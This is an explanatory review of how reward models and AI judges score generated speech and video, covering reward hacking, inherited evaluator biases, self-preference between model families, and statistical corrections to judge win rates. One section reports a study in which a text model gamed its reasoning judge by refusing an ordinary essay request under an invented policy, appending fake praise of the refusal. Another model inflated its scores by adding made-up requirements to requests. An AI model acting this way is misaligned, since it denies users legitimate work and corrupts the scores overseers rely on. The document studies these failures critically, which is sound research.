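People made the judgments in the last two columns. Net preference is the share of videos judged better than the original generator's minus the share judged worse. It covers only how well the videos matched the prompt, and the tests didn't measure whether motion or appearance got worse in exchange.

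The claim about reward hacking rests on the spread of reward scores late in training. With small reward models, the scores settled into a narrow range, while those from the 26-billion-parameter model stayed spread out. Wu and colleagues take the narrowing as a sign that the generator had begun to produce uniform, high-scoring output. This is suggestive, but a generator that had learned to follow every prompt well would also get uniform scores. The spread also depends on the reward model, since one that gives more extreme scores will show more variation on the same clips. Human ratings of variety would have been better evidence.

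Liu, Yu and colleagues had less hopeful results with text. They tested judges with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters that gave only a score. Larger judges generally delayed the decline and led to a higher peak, but every text model ended up exploiting its judge. A larger evaluator therefore seems to allow more useful training before its score becomes unreliable. It also takes more compute, because it has to run on every clip, and Wu and colleagues pass its gradient back to the generator as well. The extra compute may be worthwhile only for large generators. Increasing the evaluator from 8 billion to 26 billion parameters raised prompt match by 3.2 points for Seedream 3.0 but by 1.8 points for a version about a fifth of its size.

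### Several evaluators at once

Several evaluators are harder to exploit than one, provided that they make different mistakes. In the example with 100 clips, averaging four evaluators with independent errors would raise the gain in quality from 1.8 to 2.2 units. If half of the error variance is common to all four, the gain would be only 2.0, and adding more evaluators could not raise it above 2.05. Evaluators trained on the same labels, or built from the same base model, probably have much of their error in common.

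Combining rewards takes work because their scales differ. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, which uses PPO, reports that learning was slow when all the rewards shared one estimate of the expected score. Its method therefore gives each reward its own small estimator on top of a shared network. This adds little computation, but each reward model still has to run.

An extra reward can also give the generator something new to exploit, as voice similarity did for Shin and colleagues. It is most useful when it measures a quality that the existing rewards do not cover and that training is likely to damage. For a speech generator rewarded for accuracy, that quality would be intonation, which is also the hardest to score automatically.

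### Fresh labels from people

Collecting new labels on the generator's current output addresses the cause more directly than the other remedies. Once the generator has found a quirk, the new pairs contain it, and people can reject it. Pairs labeled before training don't give people that chance if the quirk was too rare to appear in them.

Shin and colleagues used 200 pairs per round, which suggests that the batches can be small, at least for one voice and one kind of conversation. At the same estimated price, their three rounds would have cost about $430. A general-purpose generator would need more pairs because it can go wrong in many more ways. Each round also adds a delay while people listen, and a later round doesn't necessarily improve the generator. Shin and colleagues suggest that the pairs became less informative as training went on, which may explain why the third round's rating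 fell.

Developers can use new pairs to train the generator directly, as here, or to update the reward model. Updating the reward model makes more sense for a long online run, because the corrected model can score many thousands of new clips.

### Does a judge that reasons resist exploitation?

A judge that writes out its reasoning might detect a trick that a judge giving only a score would miss. To test this, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale used gpt-oss-120b, a large open language model, as the "gold standard" in place of human raters. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the team used these scores to train smaller judges. Some gave only a score. Others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and were then trained further with reinforcement learning. Each judge supplied the reward for training text models, and gpt-oss-120b graded the results.

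Most text models trained with a judge that gave only a score eventually got close to that judge's maximum, while their grades from gpt-oss-120b fell. When the judge was a reasoning model with four or eight billion parameters, both scores rose, so by the team's standard, reasoning had solved the problem.

One text model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, learned to refuse ordinary requests. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it generated a refusal claiming that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added a line that looked like the end of its answer, followed by a note praising the refusal and an invented policy banning exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 answers they inspected. The evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, gave the essay refusal a 9, and rewriting the evaluator's instructions to warn against the trick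 didn't help.

The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compared the answers on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. This small model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A model trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored even higher by adding made-up requirements to the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real.

So reasoning did not make the judge resistant to exploitation, and it seems to have made the exploits more general, because the small judge had copied its teacher closely enough to share its weaknesses. When judges were trained by reinforcement learning alone, without the teacher's reasoning, text models trained with them got high scores from those judges but not from gpt-oss-120b, which supports this explanation. Giving a score-only judge a list of criteria written by gpt-oss-120b didn't prevent hacking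 either.

Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test did not predict how the judges would affect training. The largest score-only judge scored slightly higher on agreement than the smaller reasoning judge (0.88 against 0.86), yet the two led to very different behaviour in training.

The reasoning judges also required a lot of compute. A full run took about 120 hours, with 32 GPUs training the text model and another 32 running the judge.

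The study covered only text, and this particular trick requires a model that can choose its wording. A speech generator reading a fixed sentence can't use words to sway its judge, but a conversational speech model could, and a video generator could perhaps put flattering text on screen. The problem with the teacher carries over more directly. If a speech judge was trained on Gemini's written reasons, a favorable rating from Gemini is weak evidence that a generator trained with that judge has improved.

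### Signs to watch during training

The most useful sign of exploitation is a gap between the training score and a measure not used in training. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* tracked PickScore, a separate preference model, while training an image generator for 150 steps. Both scores rose, so it reported no obvious hacking in that short run. If the training score keeps rising while the second score levels off, it is time to stop training and listen to the outputs. The second evaluator should use a different base model and different training labels, since gpt-oss-120b failed as a check on judges it had taught. Even then, it can't replace occasional blind comparisons by people.

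A sudden jump in the score also deserves attention. In the reasoning-judge study, grades from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably around the time the text models learned their trick. A developer who sees such a jump when training a speech or video generator should check the newest clips before treating it as an improvement.

Falling variety is easy to measure. For speech, a program can record the pitch range, pause lengths and speaking rate on a fixed set of sentences, and compare them with the generator's values before training. For video, it can record the amount of movement, the range of colours and how much clips made from the same prompt differ. These measurements would have shown both the narrower pitch range in Shin and colleagues' work and the drop in motion under VideoDPO. Some loss of variety is normal because training is meant to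 remove bad clips, so a drop doesn't prove hacking, but it is a reason to listen to or watch the clips.

A recurring mannerism is harder for a program to find because nobody knows in advance what it will be. It might be a breath before every sentence, a slow zoom or the same golden light. People notice such habits quickly when they go through many clips from unrelated prompts in one sitting, but the sample has to be large enough. If a mannerism appears in 5% of clips, someone who checks 20 clips has a 36% chance of never encountering it, and someone who checks 100 has less than a 1% chance.

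## Biases an evaluator inherits from the systems around it

Some of the errors a generator learns to exploit come from the evaluator's own design, while others are inherited from its training clips, the parts it shares with the generator, its teacher model, or the people who labeled its data. Collecting more comparisons doesn't average out the inherited errors. The evidence for them is uneven, and for speech there is often only an argument that they exist.

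### Clips from older generators

VideoScore, a reward model from 2024, was trained on clips from early video generators. When Liu and colleagues tested it on GenAI-Bench, which also has clips from early generators, it picked the video people preferred in 71.7% of pairs, excluding ties. On VideoGen-RewardBench, which has clips from newer generators, its accuracy was 50.2%, about the same as guessing. For picture quality alone, its accuracy was 47.7%, slightly below chance.

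Part of this drop may not be due to age. VideoScore and GenAI-Bench share at least two authors, who may have brought similar ideas about what makes a good video to both, while Liu's group collected the labels for the newer benchmark. VisionReward, which another team built at about the same time as VideoReward, lost only five points between the two benchmarks, and VideoReward did equally well on both. VideoReward's training data included a small share of older clips, which may have been enough to keep it accurate on them.

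SpeechJudge-GRM's drop in accuracy on newer speech generators also can't be attributed to their newness alone, because the pairs it compared were closer in quality too. Either way, nothing signals that an evaluator is out of date, because it still produces scores and its accuracy on the benchmark from its own period doesn't fall.

### Parts shared with the generator

A sound-quality model and a speech recogniser filtered and labelled the training data for Fish Audio's S2, and later supplied its rewards. According to the *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report*, this removes a mismatch between data and reward. A reward model built separately may have learned from a different kind of audio, and would then score the generator by a standard that the generator's own training data did not meet. Reusing the two models also means the company has fewer to build. People supplied the quality labels and checked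 the recogniser's training data.

The objection to using the same model to prepare training data and score the generator's output is that any mistake gets made twice. Suppose the recogniser labels sighs as "inhale" in the training data. The generator learns to sigh when a script asks for an inhale, the recogniser transcribes the sigh as "inhale", and the clip gets full marks. Or suppose the quality model treats husky voices as noisy. It removes husky recordings from the training data, then penalises any huskiness the generator still produces.

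Fish Audio also used the same pretrained speech model, w2v-BERT 2.0, in two parts of S2. It built the quality model on w2v-BERT and trained the codec's most important codes to predict w2v-BERT's internal activations. Those codes may therefore hold little information about a feature of speech that w2v-BERT represents poorly, and the quality score may not reflect that feature either.

Fish Audio doesn't compare its rewards with independently built ones, so the benefit and the harm are both argued but not measured. However, it calculates word error rates with outside recognisers, Whisper and Paraformer, and those rates would have shown it if the recogniser used for rewards had been training S2 to say the wrong words.

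Some image developers go further and build the reward model from the generator itself. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* describes a reward model built from the image generator SD3.5-Medium and then used to train the same generator. It scores images in the generator's own compressed form, which made peak memory 51% lower than with a reward model based on a vision-language model, but it was somewhat less accurate on human preferences (71.5% against 74.8%). A network that fails to distinguish two textures when generating images may also fail to distinguish them when scoring. One short run showed no obvious reward hacking, but that isn't enough to rule the problem out. The same concern would apply to GT-SVJ, the judge that Shekhar and colleagues made from CogVideoX, if someone used it to train CogVideoX.

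### The teacher's habits

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their judge's style of reasoning "still inherits biases from the teacher", Gemini-2.5-Flash, but they don't identify those biases. They found that the judge's remaining mistakes cluster in a few kinds of cases. When it compares a clean but robotic clip with a slightly noisy but lively one, it can give too much weight to cleanness. It also has trouble with whispers and very high-pitched emotional speech.

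Gemini, the human labels or the underlying Qwen model could equally be responsible for this. Training the same judge twice on the same pairs, with reasons written by two different teachers, would be a fairly inexpensive way to see whether the mistakes change with the teacher. For now, the best evidence that a teacher's weaknesses pass to its student comes from text, where the tricks that fooled small reasoning judges also fooled gpt-oss-120b, the model that had taught them.

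The question has some commercial importance because Google also sells speech generators. A judge that learned to reason from Gemini could favour the qualities Google's developers aim for, and this preference would be hard to notice from the judge's written explanations.

### Who rated the clips, and what they were asked

Zhang and colleagues say that the SpeechJudge data mainly reflect the preferences of Chinese and Chinese-English bilingual listeners, who judged the English clips as second-language speakers. The listeners' lower agreement on English shows only that the English labels are noisier. Showing a bias would require native English speakers to judge the same clips and prefer different ones.

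An evaluator that works well in one language can also misjudge speech in another. In VOICE-H, Askable Labs ranked Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.1 Flash fifth of 17 generators in English, seventh of 14 in Spanish and twelfth of 14 in French. French listeners complained about its accuracy 15.1 times per 100 appearances, compared with 2.2 times in English. The most likely reason is that the model speaks French badly, rather than that French listeners are stricter. An evaluator trained only on the English votes would have had few examples of such faults.

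Evidence on accent is indirect. Askable Labs lists unfamiliar accents, muffled sound and background noise among the things that put raters off the recordings of real people, but it has no separate figure for accent. Those recordings ranked third from last among 18 systems for accuracy, even though the text came from them. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to penalize accents as well as poor sound quality.

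The first obstacle to measuring gender bias is missing data. *MOS-Bias* (2026), which describes itself as the first study of whether mean opinion scores reflect all groups of listeners equally, used a toolkit that supports many public speech-quality datasets. Only one of them, BVCC, records the gender of both speaker and listener. It has 7,106 clips, each rated by eight people. The other datasets can't be used to check whether men and women rated male and female voices differently. Published measurements of age bias in learned speech evaluators are hard to find, which is not evidence that the evaluators are fair or unfair.

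The question put to raters also shapes what an evaluator learns. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, paired actors' recordings with synthetic versions. Listeners chose the synthetic voice 19% of the time when asked which sounded more human, and 36% of the time when asked which speaker they would rather talk to. For the best-liked system, the second figure was 49%. Listeners preferred to talk to speakers with more varied pitch, but pitch variation mattered less when they judged which voice sounded more human.

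Girard and colleagues also tried three automatic naturalness scores. Two of them were higher for speech that listeners found less human, and none predicted whom listeners wanted to talk to. A company building a telephone agent could easily train it towards the wrong goal by using such a score. Testing only one voice per system could also mislead the company, because voices within a system differed about three-quarters as much as the systems differed from each other.

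### Training and grading with the same evaluator

Liu and colleagues used VideoReward as a stand-in for human taste, both to label their generator's training pairs and to compute its win rates. They did this so that every training method pursued the same target and the methods could be compared fairly. This is a reasonable way to choose an algorithm, but it can't show that the target was a good one.

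On VBench's prompts, VideoReward rated the picture quality of the Flow-DPO version higher 93.4% of the time, but VBench's own quality score fell slightly, from 84.4 to 84.2. The two measures cover different things, and viewers did prefer the Flow-DPO videos. Still, someone who saw only the 93.4% figure would have expected a much bigger change than VBench measured.

The overlap can be harder to see when it is between the judge and the model that prepared the test texts. To test S2 on a benchmark of difficult speech, Fish Audio had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite the texts to include instructions for delivery. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared S2's readings with those of an OpenAI system and chose S2 81.9% of the time. The rewrites may have added cues that a Gemini judge responds to. Similar rewriting also raised S2's score from 0.483 to 0.515 on another test, which used a purpose-built evaluator, so some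 of the benefit probably isn't specific to Gemini. The published comparison doesn't include S2's win rate on the original texts, which would have shown how much the rewriting mattered.

*M5-TTS* keeps reward and evaluation further apart by grading the result with VoiceJudge, an in-house model that wasn't one of its rewards. VoiceJudge rated M5-TTS above a rival in 85% of 311 pairs, and in 86% when the developers swapped the order within each pair. They also made sure that none of the test audio had appeared in VoiceJudge's training data. But the only evidence that VoiceJudge is reliable is the developers' statement that it agreed well with people in internal tests. They plan to release it, which would let outsiders check.

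### How to measure favouritism towards a model's own family

Companies that make judges often make generators too, so a judge may favour generators from the same company. Comparing raw scores can't show whether it does. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of text models, points out that a judge may score its own answers higher simply because they are better. The study corrects for this by subtracting a trusted outside judgment of quality. For clips, that judgment would come from listeners.

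A crossed test uses listeners and one judge from each of two families, all comparing the same pairs. These figures are invented:

| Who compared the clips | Chose family A's clip | Chose family B's clip |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 52% | 48% |
| Judge from family A | 61% | 39% |
| Judge from family B | 47% | 53% |

Compared with the listeners, family A's judge favours its own family's clips by 9 points, and family B's judge favours its own by 5. Without the listeners, a developer would see only a 14-point gap between the judges and couldn't tell how much each contributed. The second judge is needed because the 9 points might reflect a difference in the clips rather than favouritism, such as family A's clips being louder. If family B's judge had also favoured A's clips, choosing them 58% of the time, loudness would be the more likely explanation.

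Even in the example, the two judges average 54% for family A, two points more than the listeners. If both judges are equally biased toward their own families, that bias is 7 points for each, and the remaining 2 points are a bias toward A's clips that they share.

The test needs many pairs to detect a small lean. If a judge and the listeners choose different clips in 35% of pairs, the difference between their overall percentages has a margin of error of about 6 points either way with 400 pairs. That is small enough to detect a lean of 9 points but not 5. With 1,000 pairs, the margin is just under 4 points. Labelling 1,000 pairs would cost about $700 at the price Zhang and colleagues estimated.

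REAL's estimates are most accurate when listeners are nearly evenly split. An inaccurate judge pulls every win rate towards 50%, which makes weak systems look better and strong ones worse. Song and colleagues think this explains REAL's two large errors. The system it underrated was Qwen3-TTS. Because one of REAL's teachers was a Qwen model, readers could mistake that error for a bias against Qwen models. For the two systems with win rates nearer 50%, REAL's estimates were within a percentage point of the listeners' figures.

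### What direct tests have found

Tests on generated speech and video are scarce. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025) has most of what a crossed test needs. Eight people and model judges from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba compared 512 pairs of speech clips, some of them made by OpenAI's and Alibaba's systems. But the pairs covered eight systems, with about 64 pairs each, so the margin of error for one system would be 12 points and only very strong favouritism would be detectable.

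More evidence comes from images. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, had four generators add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 photographs. Three judges then accepted or rejected each edited photograph.

| Edits made by | Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted | GPT-4o and Claude accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 85.0% | 99.7% |
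| Google | 74.4% | 98.1% |
| OpenAI | 62.5% | 97.5% |
| Black Forest Labs (Flux) | 38.1% | 74.8% |

Ruck and colleagues conclude that Gemini did not favour Google, since it accepted fewer of Google's edits than the whole jury did. But Gemini was stricter with everyone. It accepted Google's edits 12 percentage points more often than OpenAI's, while the other two judges found them almost equally good. That could be favouritism, or Gemini's stricter judging may have detected a real difference in quality that the other two missed. No people rated the images, so the question remains open.

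The OpenAI half of the test has a different problem, which is that its figures can't all be right. GPT-4o's reported acceptance rates for OpenAI's edits average 86%, so Claude would have had to accept 109% of those edits for the two models together to average 97.5%.

Two other image benchmarks found little sign of favouritism. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 led Google's Nano Banana Pro by 0.42 points with GPT-5 as the judge and by 0.85 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so each judge's scores were relatively more favourable to the other company's generator. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) replaced its Gemini judge with GPT-5.4 and got the same top three generators, although the next three changed places. The unchanged top three is weak evidence, because those generators were several points apart and a moderate bias could have left their order intact. Gemini had also written the checklists that both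 judges used.

*EduIllustrate* (2026) found the opposite with illustrated explanations of school problems, which mix text and diagrams. Gemini 3.0 Pro gave its own explanations 88.8%, and GPT-5 gave the same ones 79.6%. GPT-5 gave its own 81.8%, which was 20.6 points more than Gemini gave them. The paper concludes that Gemini is the less biased judge, but the same pattern would appear if Gemini were stricter. Adding the two differences cancels out strictness and leaves a combined bias of almost 30 points toward their own explanations. That is a large bias, but it comes from only 20 problems, and without human scores we can't tell how much of it comes from each judge.

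*The Single-File Test* (2026) had Gemini grade videos of web pages without labels showing which model had made each page. Gemini gave every model higher scores than the human grader did, and 17 comparisons were too few to show whether the gap was larger for pages Gemini had made.

The largest study of models favoring their own output is on image captions, so its judges look at pictures but grade text. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 multimodal models caption 4,500 images and grade one another's captions, producing almost 1.3 million scores. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and then for how good each model's captions were, they found that all 12 models still scored their own captions higher than the average judge did. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption about a beekeeper who wasn't in the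 picture.

The adjusted scores measure how unusual a judge's rating of its own captions is compared with the other judges' ratings, not how many points the judge adds. If the judges mostly agree, even a tiny bias can look extreme.

This study also has the best evidence on whether evaluators favor models that share parts with them. The open model LLaVA-1.5 gave unusually high scores to two of its successors. One of them, LLaVA-NeXT, reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and its connector, which passes image features to the language model. Koyama and colleagues suspect that this reuse causes the preference. They also found strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which have no publicly known parts in common, so reuse can't be confirmed as the explanation.

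Studies of text alone disagree:

- *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with people and found that GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points. GPT-5 favoured GPT-4o-mini's by 5.3 points on average, but was 6.2 points harsher than people on one of the five criteria.
- *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers after adjusting for quality. Older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.
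- *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text. It also cites an experiment with 20 judges and pairs of equal quality, in which eight judges favoured themselves and nine did the reverse.

One explanation for self-preference in text is that judges give higher marks to wording they find predictable, and a model's own wording is predictable to it. This may not apply to clips, because a judge that hears audio but writes only text hasn't learned to predict sound, so its own company's speech may not be especially predictable to it. A model that also produces speech might be different. Since these results give developers little basis for predicting whether a judge will favor its own company's clips, they have good reason to run the crossed test on the particular judge and generators they use.

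### How a small lean grows

A judge with a slight bias does limited damage if it only grades clips, but more if its choices become training data. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of a generator's clips have a slight smile in the voice and that listeners have no preference. When a pair contains one clip of each kind, the judge picks the one with the smile 55% of the time. The developers keep the judge's choice from each pair and train the next generator to imitate those clips.

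If *p* is the current share of smiling clips, the next generator's share is

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 0.55

The first term covers pairs in which both clips contain a smile, and the second covers pairs in which only one does. The share rises from 50% to 52.5% in the first round, a change too small for most listening tests to detect. After ten rounds it reaches 73%.

Training each new judge on the previous judge's choices makes this worse. Clips with smiles win more often in that data, so the new judge may treat smiling as a sign of quality and prefer it more strongly. If the preference grows by two points each round, from 55% to 57% and so on, 96% of clips show a smile after ten rounds.

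This is a calculation, and there seem to be no measurements over several generations of speech or video models. The closest real case is the LLaVA models. LLaVA-OneVision, the second successor that LLaVA-1.5 favoured, learned partly from captions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model. A preference could have passed from one model to the next this way, but too much else changed between versions to be sure.

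### Which remedies have evidence

**A mixed panel of judges** has the best support as a way to reduce self-preference. Koyama and colleagues combined five models from different developers and measured a self-preference of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. The panel agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did on one set of captions and slightly less well on another. A panel of two scored 1.31, no better than GPT-4o alone. Building a panel also takes human labels. The team used about 26,000 human-rated captions to set the panel's weights.

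A panel of evaluators can cancel only the biases that its members don't share. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites a study of web content in which Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of the preference rules. If models that judge speech are as alike, a panel would remove favouritism towards one company but leave most other biases in place.

**Leaving out related judges** takes less work. Ruck and colleagues recomputed their rankings after excluding each judge's grades of its own company's edits, and the order of the generators stayed the same. This is a sensible routine check, but it does nothing about a bias that all the judges share.

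In the caption study, giving the judge human captions as reference answers lowered GPT-4o's self-preference score from 1.08 to 0.55 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.84 to 2.64.

**Keeping only stable verdicts**, those that stay the same when the options are reordered, can help or hurt. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had judges choose the best of several images for 300 prompts about particular cultures, then compared the choices with human ratings. A four-billion-parameter judge picked the first image 49% of the time, compared with 28% expected by chance. Filtering for stable choices made its selections much better, but requiring agreement with a weaker second judge kept the wrong ones. An eight-billion-parameter judge had almost no position bias, so the order filter mostly threw away good choices. A developer who upgrades the judge therefore has to test the filters again.

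The smaller judge also chose images that people rated as slightly more stereotyped. Combining its choices across different image orders removed any detectable effect, so the bias may have come from the position of the images rather than from how the judge assessed the cultures.

The obvious remedy for bias that comes from raters is to recruit listeners who resemble the eventual users, including native speakers of each language. The argument for this is strong, but it still needs a direct test that trains the same evaluator separately on ratings from two groups of listeners. Developers can at least record each rater's first language, accent, age and gender when they collect the labels, because they can rarely recover this information later.

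## Testing a judge before it replaces listeners

How much human listening a developer can replace depends on how the judge's verdicts will be used. A generator can learn from labels with many random errors, as Google's music generator did. However, even a small bias toward one generator can reverse a release decision. To measure both random error and bias, a developer needs a few hundred pairs that people have judged and that were not used to train the judge.

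### Agreement between people comes first

If six people hear each of 300 pairs, the developer can measure a typical listener's accuracy by comparing each person with the majority of the other five. The developer can then compare the judge with the same majorities. At the price Zhang and colleagues estimated for speech, the 1,800 judgments would cost about $500.

How good a judge looks can depend on how well people do the same task. With four joined examples, GPT-4o-Audio scored 71.0% on the naturalness of English synthetic speech and 70.0% on whether two clips had the same speaker. When Manakul and colleagues gave two people the same tasks, they scored 71.0% on naturalness and 83.0% on speaker identity. Guessing would score 50%, so the model's gain over guessing matched the human gain on naturalness but was only 61% of it on speaker identity. On Thai speech, where the model scored 64.0% and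 people scored 77.5%, the model's gain was about half the human gain.

A judge can be more accurate than a typical listener. MOSANET+, a purpose-built quality predictor, reached 85.0% on the same English pairs. The labels for those pairs came from average ratings, and a model trained on many people's ratings can predict an average better than one person can. Still, a judge that is much less accurate than a single listener isn't ready to replace one.

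### Where a good average can mislead

MOSANET+ scored only 62.5% on the Thai pairs, so its English result would have been a poor guide to its accuracy in Thai. Developers should report accuracy separately for each language, speaking style and generator. Each group needs more pairs than people tend to expect, because if a judge's accuracy is about 77%, the margin of error is 12 points either way with 50 pairs and 6 points with 200.

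The size of the quality gap within a pair matters most, because it differs so much between a benchmark and a training run. A judge that is right on 90% of easy pairs and 62% of close ones scores 76% on a test set with equal numbers of each. If nine in ten training pairs are close, its accuracy there is about 65%. A simple way to sort the pairs is by the panel's votes, since a 6–0 vote usually means a wider gap than a 4–2 vote.

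Some generators should appear only in the test. Holding back individual pairs isn't enough, because the judge will already have learned what each generator sounds like. A test on the six generators SpeechJudge-GRM was trained on would have missed its drop in performance on newer ones. Some prompts and voices should also appear only in the test. CodeSOTA's *From human Elo to a small TTS judge* describes a speech judge trained on just 147 votes in May 2026. Its accuracy on groups of prompts held back from training ranged from 48% to 80%. It also gave Qwen3-TTS a rating of 1626 with one voice and 1113 with another, so a test with one voice per generator may mostly measure the voice.

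### Order, loudness and length

The order of the clips affects a judge more on some tasks than on others, so the developer should run the swap test on the task the judge will do. Manakul and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Audio gave the same verdict in both orders on 89.8% of pairs when judging the content of spoken answers, but on at most 61.5% when judging the naturalness of English speech.

The developer can test whether loudness affects the judge by running it on the original clips and again after equalising their volume, then counting how many verdicts change. CodeSOTA equalised its clips before scoring them because its judge used loudness as an input. This reduced the differences in level from about 2.9 decibels either way to 0.3.

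Pairs that people rated as ties can reveal other biases, because a fair judge should have no systematic preference within them. Manakul and colleagues took tied pairs of spoken answers in which one was noticeably longer, and GPT-4o-Audio chose the longer answer 49.3% of the time and the shorter one 37.9%. A developer could use tied pairs to check for preferences in pitch, speed or amount of movement in the same way. If the judge and a generator come from the same company, this is also the stage to run the crossed test for favouritism.

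### Ranking whole systems

Developers should test a judge on rankings of systems as well as on single pairs, since it can do well on one and badly on the other. But a correct ranking of a few systems is weak evidence, because guessing would put four systems in the right order once in 24 attempts on average, and wide differences between the systems make the task easier.

The most relevant test compares two versions of one generator that listeners can only just tell apart. If listeners prefer the new version 55% of the time, a developer needs about 780 decisive votes for an 80% chance of showing that the preference is real. With one listener per pair, that would cost about $220. The developer should also record whether each of the judge's win rates is above or below the listeners', and by how much, since a judge can rank versions correctly and still be badly wrong about how often listeners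 prefer one to another.

### Why the judge's win rate is off

Suppose listeners prefer generator A's clip in 60% of pairs, and the judge is right 77% of the time regardless of which clip they prefer. It picks A in 77% of the pairs that A should win and in 23% of the pairs that A should lose, so it reports a win rate of

0.60 × 0.77 + 0.40 × 0.23 = 55.4%

Running the judge on more pairs only makes it more certain of the wrong number. If the errors really are even, the developer can undo the distortion:

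(0.554 − 0.23) / (0.77 − 0.23) = 60%

Suppose the judge is right on 85% of the pairs that A should win and 65% of those that B should win. Its overall accuracy is still 77%, but it picks A in 65% of all pairs, and the same correction turns this into 78%. The corrected figure is much further from the true 60% than the raw one.

An older formula from medical testing, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, handles uneven errors by using both accuracies. If *s*ₐ is the judge's accuracy on pairs that A should win and *s*ᵦ its accuracy on pairs that B should win, then

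true win rate = (reported rate + *s*ᵦ − 1) / (*s*ₐ + *s*ᵦ − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.65 + 0.65 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.65 − 1), or 60%. The formula magnifies errors when the judge is inaccurate. With accuracies of 64% and 50%, the denominator is 0.14, so a one-point error in the reported rate becomes an error of about seven points in the result.

It also fails if the judge's accuracies were measured on a different generator from the one being tested. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with language models that answered biology questions. One judge distinguished right answers from wrong ones moderately well for one model (a denominator of 0.38) but barely at all for the other (0.09). Using one model's error rates for both could produce a confident result in favour of the worse model. A speech developer runs the same risk by measuring a judge's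 errors on last year's generator and applying those error rates to this year's.

### Combining many machine verdicts with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference corrects a judge's estimate without modeling its errors. The developer runs the judge on a large set of pairs, has people hear a random sample of similar pairs, and subtracts the judge's average error on that sample. Say the judge picks generator A in 58% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs, the judge picks A 57% of the time and listeners pick it 53% of the time. The judge overestimates A's share by four points on this sample, so the corrected estimate for A is 54%.

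On its own, the judge would have reported 58%, with a margin of only one point either way. The corrected margin depends mostly on how often the judge and the listeners disagree. If they disagree on 23% of the 500 pairs, it is

1.96 × √[(0.23 − 0.04²)/500 + 0.58 × 0.42/10,000] = 4.3 points

The 500 human votes alone give 53%, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. Adding the 10,000 machine verdicts therefore reduces that margin by about a tenth of a point.

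A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

listeners' rate + *λ* × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the shared pairs)

With *λ* = 0, the judge has no influence, and *λ* = 1 gives the plain method. The best value depends on how strongly the two sets of votes are correlated. Here it is about 0.52, which gives an estimate of 53.5% and reduces the margin to 3.7 points. The table repeats the calculation for better and worse judges, always with 500 human votes.

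| Judge and listeners disagree on | Margin, plain method | Margin, best weighting | Human votes needed for the best-weighted margin without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of pairs | 2.9 points | 2.7 points | 1,290 |
| 23% | 4.3 points | 3.7 points | 690 |
| 32% | 5.0 points | 4.1 points | 570 |

The bottom row is plausible. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 disagreed with people on about 32% of text comparisons. In a close contest, the plain method stops helping when the judge disagrees with people around 25% of the time, and above that rate the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

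The result in the top row may not be achievable for speech. Two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators agreed 69% of the time when ties were excluded. If *a* is that agreement rate and the contest is close, a judge can explain at most 2*a* − 1 of the variation in single votes, which is 38% here. Even a judge that predicted exactly how listeners would split on every pair could therefore reduce the margin only from 4.4 to about 3.5 points, making 500 votes about as precise as 800 without a judge. Panels would make the human verdicts more predictable, but each verdict would then require several votes.

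A mediocre judge therefore saves few listener votes when the aim is an unbiased measurement. In the 23% case, it saves the developer about 190 votes, or roughly $50 at Zhang and colleagues' price per judgment. Judges save far more when they label training data, where the developer needs tens of thousands of labels and can tolerate some error.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare text answers. The study used two judges on three pairs of models, treated a random 10% of the votes as known, and repeated the split 1,000 times. In three of the six cases, the raw judge's 90% confidence interval never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should.

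Those intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, though. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points without any judge. The correction made the judge's estimate honest, but there is no sign that it saved any human votes. (The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which is close to useless.)

### How leaderboards use people in 2026

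Public speech leaderboards still rely on votes to measure overall quality. On TTS Arena, a visitor types a line, hears two anonymous systems read it, and picks the one that sounds more human. Artificial Analysis' Speech Arena uses prompts from settings such as customer service and asks people to listen to at least three seconds of each clip.

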